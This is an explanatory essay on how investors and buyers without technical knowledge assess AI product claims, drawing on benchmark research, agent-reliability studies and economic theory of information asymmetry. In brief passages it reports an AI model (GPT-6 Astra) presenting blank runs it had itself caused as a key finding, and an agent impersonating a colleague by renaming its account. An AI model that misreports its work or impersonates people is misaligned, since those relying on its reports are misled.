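# How investors and buyers without technical knowledge judge what AI products can do

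## What an investor or buyer has to judge

Investors in artificial intelligence (AI) companies and buyers of AI products have to judge what the products can do, but most of them cannot check the technical claims without help. A fund manager may be skilled at reading accounts, and a hospital director may know exactly where the wards lose time, but neither can tell from a presentation whether the software will do what its vendor promises.

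The seller of an AI product knows more about its quality than the buyer does, which economists call information asymmetry. Investors and buyers try to narrow this gap through due diligence, the checks they make before committing money. Technical due diligence tests whether the technology exists and works as claimed. The evidence is often a demonstration, using cases and conditions that the seller chose. Less often it is a pilot, a limited trial in the buyer's own setting before full purchase.

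### Four questions about feasibility

It is hard to define what it means for an AI product to work. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions and finds fault with each. "Fit for its intended use" fails when the intended use is impossible. "Lives up to the vendor's claims" lets the vendor choose a specification that does not solve the customer's problem. "Meets the expectations of everyone concerned" covers so much of AI ethics that it obscures performance. The paper instead catalogues failures, drawing on 283 cases reported between 2012 and 2021.

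Someone about to spend money can use a narrower notion. A product is feasible if it can do the promised task, in the customer's own conditions, at a cost that makes it worth having. That breaks up into four questions:

1. Does the technology exist?
2. Does it work on the vendor's cases?
3. Does it work on the customer's cases?
4. Does it pay?

In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper on inferring "criminality" from a person's face. Raji and colleagues class this as a conceptually impossible task, because nothing plausible connects the data to the thing predicted. Any product built on the idea fails on the first question, whether the task can be done at all, and better engineering would not fix that.

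Failures on the vendor's own cases seldom come to light, since the vendor picks the cases. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that sold personality profiles of voters, comes close. Its system existed and gave people scores, but the scores were barely better than chance. (The fit is imperfect, because that verdict concerns the product in general and not a set of cases the company selected.)

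Face recognition already worked in many places when New York's transit authority, the MTA, ran a pilot of it. The pilot's reported error rate was 100%, but the programme went ahead.

A buyer also has to judge whether a product will save more money than it costs. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, with about the context a new employee would get, one attempt each and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models met 65% of the standards on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count a task done to that level as failed, because a person still has to find and fix each mistake. Whether such output saves money depends on how long the checking and fixing take. If a report takes an employee four hours, and checking and fixing a model's draft takes three, the buyer gains an hour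 of the employee's time, less the price of the tool. If checking and fixing take four hours, the buyer loses the price of the tool. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, remark that many tasks already don't justify paying for Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models.

### Who decides, and what they normally check

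Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young private companies, mostly judge the people running them. Gompers, Gornall and colleagues surveyed 885 investors at 681 firms for *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (2019). The average firm looked at 200 companies a year and invested in four. The management team was an important factor for 95% of firms and the most important for 47%; the product was important for 74%. Firms spent an average of 118 hours on due diligence per deal and called ten references, but funds specialising in information technology spent only 76 hours, and 44% of respondents said they often decide on gut feeling. The survey predates the current AI boom. Focusing on the team still makes sense when a company has no finished product, because there may be little else to examine, but investors then largely have to take the founders' word on the four questions.

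Technical due diligence does not always establish whether a product will work for its customers. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) describes it as covering the underlying technology, how unique it is and how soon it may become obsolete. Uniqueness and obsolescence affect what the company is worth, but a unique product can still fail on the customer's cases.

Stock market investors rarely try the product and work mainly from what a listed company publishes. Company purchasing teams do see the product, usually in a demonstration. They typically compare price, contract terms, security and fit with existing systems, and call one or two customers whom the vendor suggests.

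Public agencies have the most formal process. They publish a request for proposals, score the bids against set metrics and send the contract to lawyers. Some governments, including Canada's, add a checklist for AI. Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Procurement Checklists*, examined two such checklists and spoke to officials who had seen them used. They compare the checklists to a pilot's, which makes a pilot safer but does not enable a passenger to fly. Without an expert to question the vendor's answers, officials may judge them by whether they sound plausible. Small contracts can also fall outside the process, which is a problem because pilot projects are small by design. One city used such a contract to buy AI analysis of street-camera footage for a parking study.

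Hospitals in the United States can rely partly on the Food and Drug Administration, whose guidelines for AI in medical software emphasize performance, as Raji and colleagues note. A hospital can begin by asking about clearance and published studies, but these don't settle how well the software will work on its own patients.

### Why AI is harder to judge than ordinary software

A conventional program that adds the right tax to a supplier's invoice in a demonstration will add it next month too. It may have bugs, but a bug usually repeats, so somebody can find it. A system that learned its behaviour from examples gets a certain share of invoices right, and one demonstration reveals very little about that share.

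*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers ran each model five times on each task, with the adjustable randomness turned off where the model allowed it. Models that could solve a task often failed on some of the five runs. Some also did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning, although most coped well with deliberate technical faults. Accuracy rose a good deal over that period, but overall reliability rose only a little. The study used two benchmarks and one software set-up for each, so the size of the gap between accuracy and reliability may differ elsewhere.

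A buyer also has to judge the data behind a product. Zick and colleagues describe an algorithm that estimates how ill patients are from how much healthcare they have used. Its predictions of use may be accurate for every ethnic group. But people with poor access to doctors use less care when equally ill, so the algorithm gives them too little care. A buyer who relies on the vendor's accuracy figure would therefore misjudge the algorithm, even though the figure is correct.

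Performance can also drop when the setting changes. For example, a tumour-detection system trained on scans of older patients may do worse after a new guideline lowers the screening age. The product can also change the data itself, as when students learn to write for an automatic essay grader. External validation, in which people other than the maker test the product on data the maker did not use, is therefore much better evidence than a demonstration, though it only helps a buyer whose cases resemble the test data.

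Finally, an AI product's success on one task is little evidence that it will succeed at the next. A human candidate's brilliance at something hard is decent evidence of competence at something related, but the same inference often fails for AI. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's index of mathematics tests while trailing Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering. When Epoch tried models on its own work, they proposed promising research directions but did poorly on the experiments. GPT-6 Astra set a limit on output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported the blanks as a key finding about the models under test.

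### Why a benchmark score is not a forecast

Vendors often answer doubts with a benchmark score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that stand for some ability. In GSM8K, for example, the task is solving grade-school word problems, the metric is the number of exactly correct answers, and the ability is "multi-step mathematical reasoning". A buyer of invoice software wants to know about the ability, and ultimately how well the software handles invoices, but has only the number of correct answers.

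Using a benchmark score to judge how well a product will process invoices requires evidence that the score predicts performance in deployment, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls predictive validity. Such evidence is scarce. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks published between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so a lead of a point or two may be noise. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which compares 53 models on 56 benchmarks, concludes that "few, if any" benchmarks have properly validated measurement. Newer tests are more realistic (SemiAnalysis built its 206 tasks with 14 specialised data firms), but the older problems remain.

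Hong and colleagues give reasons why benchmark scores differ from performance on real work. Benchmark makers often set the difficulty to distinguish new models from old ones rather than from human workers. They prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train a model for the test. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that outsiders often cannot tell whether the test questions were in the training data, and that rankings change with the choice of benchmarks, so a vendor can quote one where its model does well.

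Epoch's November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested those two models and four others on Epoch's own work tasks. None met the standard for employees, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's combined benchmark index.

Scores can also understate what a model can do. τ-bench simulates customer service, and 24 of its 50 airline tasks turned out to contain errors such as wrong answer keys. The models' accuracy rose when Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks.

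### A ten-step task

Suppose the invoice product is an agent, a system that carries out a chain of actions by itself. It opens the email, saves the attachment, reads the supplier's name, reads the amount, finds the purchase order, checks that the two agree, looks up the tax code, picks the cost centre, enters the invoice and schedules the payment. Each step comes out right 95 times in 100. If the steps succeed or fail independently, and the job needs all ten, the chance of a correct invoice is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times:

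0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Four invoices in ten come out wrong. For 95% to come out right, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

Each step looks reliable when shown alone, but a complete run is free of errors three times in five. Even a live demonstration will therefore probably go well, and a vendor who records three runs and shows the best will have an error-free one about 94% of the time. A buyer needs to try a fair number of cases to tell such a product from a reliable one.

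The 60% is a simplification. With the same 95% at each step, the true figure could lie anywhere between 50%, if no invoice has two errors, and 95%, if all the errors fall on the same few invoices, such as the smudged scans. A step also seems to get harder for real agents, at least in some cases, when it is part of a longer job. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, ran four experiments on two open models, and in each one asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which the short and long versions shared. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. A 95% measured on isolated steps may therefore be too high for steps in a long job. Researchers have not settled how the failure rate changes during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*,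 proposed a constant rate, but has since concluded that it falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that the usual data on success by task length cannot rule out a rising rate.

Errors also persist. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs. The error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. One agent in a simulated company, told to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for a file location, renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", wrote to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Because the sample includes only failures, it cannot show how often agents catch their mistakes and finish properly. Such recoveries would push the 60% up. *Beyond pass@1* (2026)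 nevertheless reports that reliability falls faster with task length than independent errors would imply. It attributes this to errors that come in clusters, but that can't be the whole explanation, because clustering at a fixed error rate leaves more runs without errors.

AI models can sometimes complete much longer tasks than they can complete reliably. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research organisation METR, the tasks that models finished 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they finished half the time. Those models are long out of date, but Rabanser and colleagues' finding on reliability extends to mid-2026. How useful a given success rate is depends on who checks the work. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a real help if a clerk checks every invoice, but is probably unacceptable if it pays suppliers unattended.

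### Product, company and field

What a product can do, what the company is worth and how fast AI as a whole is improving are separate judgements, and a favourable answer to one does not imply a favourable answer to the others. A fund can reasonably back a company whose product does not work yet, if it trusts the team to build one that does. A product can work and the shares still cost too much. Over 90% of the investors whom Gompers and colleagues surveyed thought that "unicorns", private companies valued above a billion dollars, were overvalued, and those who had invested in one thought so as often as the rest. Rapid progress in the field also does not make a particular vendor's invoice software any better.

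People misjudge each of these by trusting a product too much or too little. Michigan relied on an automated system, MIDAS, that falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. Undue doubt also does harm, but the news rarely covers a company turning down a useful product. Doubts also become outdated quickly. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from its trial because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right in one try. A buyer's sound reasons for rejecting a chart tool in the spring may no longer hold by autumn.

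A disappointing product doesn't prove that the vendor was dishonest. Investors told Gompers and colleagues that fewer than 30% of the companies they fund meet their projections, and most of the misses must be over-optimism by founders who believed their forecasts. Suppose the founder of the invoice company says the software will read 95% of invoices unaided by next year, and sincerely expects it to. That is over-optimism. If the founder says it reads 95% today, but the figure comes from the tidiest supplier's invoices, that is exaggeration. If typists are keying in the numbers while the founder tells investors that the software does it, that is fraud, and regulators and courts have pursued such cases. "AI washing" covers both the exaggerated claim and the invented one.

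How much a check can reveal depends on the kind of claim. Nobody can verify a forecast in advance, so investors and buyers can only give it less weight. A trial on the buyer's own invoices will expose exaggeration, but it will reveal that typists are doing the work instead of the software only if the buyer can see where the work gets done.

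## Economic theory: why unchecked claims can persist in a market

Economists have found that competition can drive out honest sellers rather than those who exaggerate, even though a trial can expose exaggeration. They have studied this problem since 1970, mostly using used cars, mechanics and job applicants as examples. Some of the same theory also justifies investing in products that will probably fail.

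### Lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) begins with used cars. The owner knows whether a car is bad (a "lemon" in American slang) but the buyer does not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they tend to keep them, and most of the cars on sale are bad.

Suppose that half of the invoice-reading products on the market work. A working product is worth 100 to a buyer, and its vendor needs at least 60 to stay in business. The other half are worth nothing and cost almost nothing to supply. A sensible buyer who cannot tell them apart offers at most 50, the average value of a purchase (0.5 × 100). Vendors of working products cannot stay in business at that price, so they leave. Buyers realise that only worthless products remain, and trade stops. Buyers and sellers lose the 40 of value they could have shared on each working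 product.

Suppose a working product costs 60 to supply and is worth 100 to a buyer, while a dud is worth nothing. If 70% of products work and buyers can't tell which ones, they will pay up to 70. Any price between 60 and 70 keeps the good vendors in business and leaves buyers better off on average. If fewer than 60% of products work, buyers won't pay enough to cover the good vendors' costs, and those vendors leave. Above that threshold, which is the cost of a working product divided by its value, duds can sell for years to buyers who know the odds.

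An inspection that reveals whether a product works can be worth paying for. Suppose 70% of products work, a working product is worth 100 to the buyer, one that doesn't work is worth nothing, and the price is 60. A buyer who doesn't inspect gains 70 − 60 = 10 on average. A buyer who inspects buys only working products and gains 0.7 × 40 = 28, before the cost of inspecting. Inspection is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than 18, which is the average amount the buyer would otherwise waste on products that don't work (0.3 × 60). If only half the products work, buyers wouldn't buy at this price without inspecting. Inspection is then worth up to 0.5 × 40 = 20 and can make sales possible again. If one product in ten works, inspection is worth only 4, because most inspections end without a purchase.

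Inspection is unlikely to remove all the products that don't work. If every buyer inspected, vendors of those products would sell nothing and give up, and then no individual buyer would have a reason to keep inspecting.

Akerlof showed that a market with many grades of quality can vanish even when every sale would benefit both sides. In his example, each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. At any price, owners offer only the cars they value at less than that price. Because of how quality is distributed in the example, the cars on offer are worth on average half the price to their owners and three quarters of the price to buyers, so nobody buys at any price.

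Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives away, as well as the money cheated buyers lose. An acting US attorney has made a similar argument about AI. Nisli, in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* (2026), reports that when the authorities charged a start-up founder with falsely claiming AI abilities, the attorney said such fraud diverts money from genuine start-ups.

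In Akerlof's model, buyers know what share of the products don't work and pay accordingly, so they are right on average. The model therefore could not explain buyers paying high prices, year after year, for products that mostly fail, but mistaken beliefs could. The textbook chapter *Asymmetric Information* describes an insect repellent too weak to repel anything. Customers buy it because they believe it works, and competition among producers pushes the price down until none of them earns a profit. A worthless product can thus stay on sale even when its sellers earn no profit, so thin profits among AI vendors are not evidence that their products work.

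In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested the theory on 330 people. In each of 30 rounds, a participant judged a skin photograph, a loan application or a hotel review, either alone or by handing the case to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time alone. Participants overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three, and underestimated it when there were six or nine. With nine bad systems, using the AI lost money on average. Yet participants who saw no quality information, or only an accuracy score that a third of the bad systems could match, still handed over about a third of their decisions. If buyers' estimates of quality had been right on average, the market would have shrunk to almost nothing.

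The accuracy score helped people avoid bad systems but did not change how often they used AI. When the researchers disclosed everything, participants made the opposite error and used AI too little. They could always pick a system that was right 90% of the time, but they used one for only 58% of the cases. Participants had only pennies at stake and, unlike a company buying software, could not ask around, so the experiment is better evidence that such errors occur than of how large they are among real buyers.

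### Products whose quality stays hidden

The owner of a lemon soon discovers the problem, but buyers of some other goods may never learn whether they bought well. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, called these credence goods because the buyer has to take them on trust. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, combined later work in a single model. For example, a driver whose car has broken down does not know whether it needs oil or a new engine. The car will run after the right repair, but it will also run if it needed only oil and the mechanic replaced the engine. The driver notices a problem only if the car needed an engine and got oil.

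Undertreatment, overtreatment and overcharging can all occur when AI products are sold. A bank that needs a fraud model may get a keyword filter, which is undertreatment. A firm may pay for the strongest model on the market to sort emails that a few fixed rules would sort equally well, which is overtreatment. A vendor may also charge for software while typists do the work, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer would call overcharging. In the last two cases the customer is satisfied because the work gets done.

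Tools that screen job applicants are good examples of credence goods, because the employer never sees how the rejected applicants would have done. If 80 of 100 applicants could do a job, a tool that picks at random will still give the employer a satisfactory hire four times in five, and the employer may well recommend it to others. Security monitors are another example, because a month without alerts may mean that nobody attacked or that the monitor missed the attack. Detectors of AI-written essays are also credence goods, because a teacher usually can't check the result unless the student admits to using AI. Invoice software is mostly not a credence good, since a supplier who hasn't been paid will complain, though a duplicate payment may go unnoticed for longer. Coding assistants aren't credence goods either, as long as somebody runs the code.

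Competition can keep the sellers of credence goods honest, but only under demanding conditions. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, customers are alike and must go through with the treatment once the seller has made a diagnosis. Either the seller is liable for supplying too little or the customer can verify what was supplied. If customers can verify the treatment, prices that give the seller equal profit on each option remove the reason to mislead. Suppose a simple tool costs the vendor 20 and a full system 60. At prices of 30 and 100, the vendor earns 10 on the tool and 40 on the system, and will recommend the system to everyone. At prices of 50 and 90, the vendor earns 30 either way and has no reason to mislead. Buyers who know the costs can recognize the incentive created by the first pair of prices and refuse to buy at them.

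Dulleck and Kerschbamer call it a very strong assumption that customers know the seller's costs, and few buyers of AI know them. The mechanism is also unreliable in practice. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) notes that in earlier experiments with people, trade often failed to last even when customers could verify what they got. In its own simulations, with language models playing both sides, no customer ever went to an expert under these rules. Simulated customers are weak evidence about human ones, but this result is consistent with the human experiments.

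If an AI product is a credence good, customers' satisfaction should have little to do with how well it performs. Independent tests could contradict this by finding that the products with the happiest customers also perform best. Until tests show such a link for a given kind of product, a buyer learns little from calling satisfied customers suggested by the vendor.

### Why "we use AI" is a weak signal

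A vendor that loses business to products that don't work has every reason to prove that its own does. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when such proof can succeed, using the example of employers who can see applicants' education but not their productivity. Some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others 2. Reaching education level *y* costs the less productive applicants *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2, perhaps because they find studying easier. Suppose employers pay 2 to everyone who reaches a certain level and 1 to everyone else. Reaching the level raises pay by 1, so the less productive applicants won't pursue it if it is above 1, and the more productive ones will if it is below 2. Any level between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, even though education in this example doesn't make anyone more productive.

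The signal works only because it is harder for weak applicants to send than for strong ones. Writing "AI-powered" in a pitch is as easy for a weak vendor as for a strong one, so both write it, and the buyer in the lemons example goes back to offering 50.

A refund guarantee costs a vendor almost nothing if its product works and all its sales revenue if the product doesn't. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and licences among the institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality. But a guarantee helps only if the buyer can tell that the product has failed, which rules out most credence goods, and only if the vendor still has the money. Reputation doesn't help much with a new company either. Spence confined his model to people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals, which fits a founder raising money for a first start-up.

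AI may be weakening signals that used to work. Writing a detailed technical report once required people who understood the technology. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) argues that, with generative AI, a company can produce a sophisticated account of its AI about as easily without the ability as with it. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, models the same problem in job applications. Weak applicants save more effort by using AI than strong ones do, and over some range of quality they can produce a better letter with less effort than a strong applicant who writes without AI. Strong applicants then need evidence that AI cannot easily supply, such as a supervised work trial. For a vendor, the nearest equivalent is a pilot.

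In Vaccari's model, more checking does not always leave the employer better informed. If a rule increases checking, the company that sells the writing tool may profit from switching from helping strong applicants to helping weak ones, which can make the two groups harder to tell apart. No one has shown this happening with AI vendors.

Spence's theory implies that share prices should not move when a company merely mentions AI, but should move when it does something a weak company could not afford to copy. If prices rise on a mention alone, either investors are making a mistake or the mention is correlated with something real. Penalties for false claims make it more expensive for companies without AI to claim they have it, so AI washing should become rarer where enforcement is credible.

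In Spence's model, employers learn how productive people are after hiring them, and they eventually correct their wrong beliefs. Investors and buyers who get evidence ten years later, or never, can stay wrong for much longer.

### Managers who care about this year's share price

Managers of listed companies may have a reason to make AI claims even when they know the claims will disappoint. *Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia* (Stein, 1988) considers managers who fear a takeover. If shareholders know too little about the company, a temporary fall in earnings can leave its shares undervalued, and a raider may then buy the company for less than it is worth. Managers therefore boost current profits at the expense of the long run. How far they go depends partly on what shareholders believe and how much the managers want to keep control.

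Stein's argument about profits also applies to announcements. Announcing an AI project can support the share price this quarter, while the evidence on whether the project works comes later. A manager who buys an AI product partly to announce it has little reason to run a trial first. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) uses Stein's model this way to explain why Chinese companies talk about AI without investing in it.

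It does not follow that investors believe the talk. In the follow-up model of Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, managers raise this year's earnings by cutting spending that outsiders cannot see, such as the time that staff devote to clients. Investors know this and mark all reported earnings down by the right amount. The managers carry on regardless, because investors would mark down an honest manager's earnings too. The amount that managers sacrifice follows from this formula:

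c′(b) = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

Here c′(b) is what the company loses next year for the last pound that the manager brings forward to this year, r is the discount rate, π is the share of the manager's stock that will sell at today's price, and α is the weight that investors put on current earnings when they forecast future ones. With r at 10%, π at 10% and α at 0.5, the manager gives up about £1.83 next year to show the last £1 now, although anything above £1.10 is a bad deal for the company. If π is zero, the figure falls to exactly £1.10.

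Companies can therefore exaggerate constantly while share prices stay right on average. A count of empty AI claims does not show that investors overestimate AI; showing that would require evidence that prices rise on such claims and later fall back. The theory about managers would be wrong if AI talk were no more common among companies whose managers are about to sell shares, or that are about to issue new ones. Stein warned that direct tests are difficult because company accounts do not show the kind of spending that managers sacrifice.

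Stein also expected start-ups to feel less of this pressure, because the current earnings of a company with an unfinished product are a poor predictor of its future. But investors still need some way to judge such a company, and if they go by the product's progress, its founders are tempted to exaggerate that progress.

### The case that investors know what they are doing

Suppose a venture fund invests the same amount in each of 20 AI companies. Nineteen become worthless and one returns 60 times its stake. The fund invested 20 stakes and got back 60, so it tripled its money, even though someone who looked only at the products would judge its choices very poor.

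Real returns are similarly uneven. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, studied American start-ups that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of all returns. *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (2023) puts the largest returns of the past two decades at between 50 and 1,000 times the amount invested.

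Investors cannot easily pick the winners in advance. Kerr and colleagues compared the scores that partners at one successful fund gave companies when they first invested with the eventual returns. The correlation was 0.1, which is close to zero, though it covers only companies that the partners liked enough to fund. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2026) used data on 26,522 start-ups to compare investors' portfolios with random draws from deals of the same year, industry and region. The real portfolios contained no more big successes than the random ones, and only slightly fewer complete failures.

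Knicker and colleagues measured success by the size of a company's next funding round because they had no data on valuations. They also included only funded deals, so the study doesn't measure how well investors reject hopeless companies. Since the real and random portfolios came from the same year and industry, the comparison could not detect whether investors were overpaying for all AI companies at once.

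Investors who cannot pick winners can still buy information in stages. In an example from Kerr and colleagues, a project costs 110 and has a 1% chance of being worth 10,000, so it loses 10 on average. If one project in ten passes an early test, and those that pass have a 10% chance of success, a project that passes is worth 0.1 × 10,000 − 110 = 890 on average. An investor could therefore pay up to 89 for the test and still break even on average. A small first investment in a start-up can serve as such a test, and Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, found that venture funds had moved towards giving a little money to more start-ups that they were more likely to abandon.

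Suppose a fund invests one equal stake in each of 20 companies, of which 19 return nothing and one returns 60 stakes. If ten of the failures fail because the product cannot do the task, and a feasibility check before investing would catch all ten, the fund would invest 10 stakes instead of 20 and still get back 60. The check is therefore worth doing if it costs less than half a stake per company. But if the check wrongly rejects the winner, the fund loses 59 stakes, so a check that does this more than about one time in six does more harm than good, even if it is free. This seems to me the best explanation of why experienced investors tolerate products that an engineer would dismiss.

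The argument does not apply to products that no amount of money could make work, such as software that detects criminality from faces, because a zero chance of a 60-fold return is worth nothing. It also applies poorly to buyers, since a hospital that buys invoice software cannot make 60 times its money. In the lemons example, at a price of 60, a buyer loses 60 on a dud but forgoes only 40 by missing a working product. Buyers should therefore worry more about duds than about missed opportunities, while a venture fund should worry more about missed opportunities.

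### The winner's curse

Investors can be right on average and still overpay. Suppose five investors independently estimate the value of a firm worth 100. Their estimates are unbiased, with a standard deviation of 20, and the investor with the highest estimate wins the deal. According to the textbook chapter *The Winner’s Curse and Linkage*, the highest of five such estimates is on average 1.16 standard deviations too high, so the winner values the firm at about 100 + 1.16 × 20 ≈ 123. The highest estimate is below the true value only if all five are, which has a 1 in 32 chance of happening.

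Thaler (1988) traces the idea of the winner's curse to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield who wrote about bids for drilling rights. Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, tested it by auctioning jars of objects, each worth $8.00, to students. According to Futility Closet's blog post *The Winner's Curse* (2015), the average estimate was $5.13 and the average winning bid was $10.01. The winners lost about $2 on average, even though the students as a group had underestimated the jars' value.

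Overpriced deals are therefore weak evidence that investors in general overestimate AI. The winner's curse should get worse with more bidders (with 20, the winner's estimate averages about 137) and with more uncertainty about the firm. If AI companies that many funds competed for were no more overpriced than the rest, the theory would be in doubt, or the funds would have learned to correct for the curse. In theory, each of five bidders can do so by subtracting 1.16 standard deviations from its estimate before bidding. The effect is also weaker because founders don't always take the highest offer.

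Buyers can suffer from the winner's curse without an auction. Suppose five vendors' products each read 90% of invoices correctly, and a company tries each on 100 invoices. Chance alone will move the scores about three points up or down, and the best of the five will score about 93%. The company buys that product and is disappointed when it reads only 90% correctly, although no vendor exaggerated.

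### Telling a mistake from a gamble

An investor who correctly believes that an AI product has a 5% chance of returning 60 times the stake is making a rational gamble, with an average return of 3 times the stake. If the true chance is only 1%, the investor has overestimated the product and will get back 0.6 of the stake on average. Observers can't distinguish the two cases from the investment alone, because the investor would put in the same amount in both.

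One fund's results are not much more informative. A fund that makes 20 independent bets, each with a 5% chance of success, has no winners about 36% of the time. If the chance is 1%, it has none about 82% of the time, which is only about twice as often. Over 1,000 bets the difference is clear, with about 50 winners against 10, but those bets take years to succeed or fail, and by then the technology has changed.

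It is quicker to ask people for the odds of success before the outcome is known. Someone who is gambling will say that the product will probably fail, while someone who is overestimating it will give a high chance of success. Researchers can compare many such answers with what happened. Behaviour also gives some clues. A gambler should want a cheap and accurate test, so an investor who turns one down is either in a hurry to close the deal or sure of the answer.

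The winner's curse complicates the comparison, because the people who end up owning a company are the ones who rated it highest, and their answers will look too optimistic even if investors as a whole are well calibrated. A fair test has to include those who declined to invest. The correction for the winner's curse also assumes that investors' errors are independent. If all five have read the same articles and heard the same predictions, their average estimate can be well above 100, and subtracting 1.16 standard deviations from the highest estimate will not correct for that.

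## Hype as a social process, and earlier waves of AI funding

Investors who have all heard the same predictions tend to make the same mistakes. Sociologists who study such shared predictions argue that even wrong predictions can shape a technology.

### How a promise becomes an obligation

Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, propose studying how people use forecasts in the present, such as to raise money or decide what to work on, rather than whether the forecasts will come true. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, describe expectations as both a cause and a result of technical work.

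Much of this research goes back to Harro van Lente's 1993 thesis on technological promises. Van Lente described a cycle in which someone makes a broad promise, funders and users turn it into specific requirements, and everyone then judges progress against those requirements and adjusts the promise.

The founder of the invoice company, for example, tells investors that software will soon read any invoice. The investors want a commitment they can hold the founder to, so they agree on a milestone of reading 95% of invoices unaided by next June. The engineers drop their work on catching duplicate payments, which isn't part of the milestone, and spend the year on the reading rate. Two rivals adopt the same target because their own investors have heard of it. In June the software reads 80%, and everyone who has put in money or time has a reason to accept that and set a new date.

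Money raised on promises that prove wrong can still leave something useful behind. *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, 2024) gives the example of Britain's railway mania, in which investors lost money in the crash but the companies used the capital to build the network. Telecoms firms likewise laid fibre-optic cable during the dotcom boom, and the internet still runs on it.

Belief cannot make an impossible product work. Brown and Michael point out that entrepreneurs gain as soon as the share price rises, while investors, patients and public bodies usually suffer when the product later fails. By then, the entrepreneurs may have moved on to the next technology, so little restrains them from exaggerating.

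A promise about a whole field usually outlasts promises about particular products. If an AI invoicing company fails, its investors may conclude that it had the wrong team and fund a rival with the same plan. That can be reasonable, but the failure then teaches them little about whether the task is feasible.

The theory is hard to test because its supporters can describe almost any technology as a story of promises. It would be less credible if investors regularly followed independent test results and ignored forecasts. Its evidence comes mostly from case studies, many of them in biotechnology.

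### Pressure to take the AI label

For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 young American start-ups whose products relied on AI or similar methods. Thirteen of them treated "AI" as a term that had no precise technical meaning and served to impress investors and customers. They resented rivals who used the label without doing anything they considered AI, but admitted to doing the same in their own marketing.

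Few could name a concrete benefit the label had brought them. One blamed investors' fear of missing out. Junior staff at a fund imagine turning down the ride-hailing company Lyft, then having their boss ask five years later why the fund missed a billion dollars.

The pressure also affected the numbers that companies reported. One entrepreneur had to show at least 90% accuracy, and would switch from "top 3" to "top 5" accuracy to get there. A top-5 score counts an answer as right if it is among the model's five best guesses. If invoice software names the right supplier first 80% of the time and in its top five 92% of the time, the vendor can advertise 92%. But software that pays bills without human review acts only on the first guess.

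Another entrepreneur trained a model on varied data so that it would work in more places. Its scores looked worse than those of competitors who trained on uniform data, and the company lost credibility. A buyer who compared the scores would have leaned toward a product more likely to fail on new cases.

Some founders resisted hype. One filled the company's website with scientific references, against marketers' advice, and thought this attracted good early customers. Several avoided venture capital or turned to crowdfunding to keep control. One recalled that venture capitalists at an earlier start-up had pushed for publicity even though the business needed to grow slowly, because a higher valuation in the next funding round would impress the investors' own backers.

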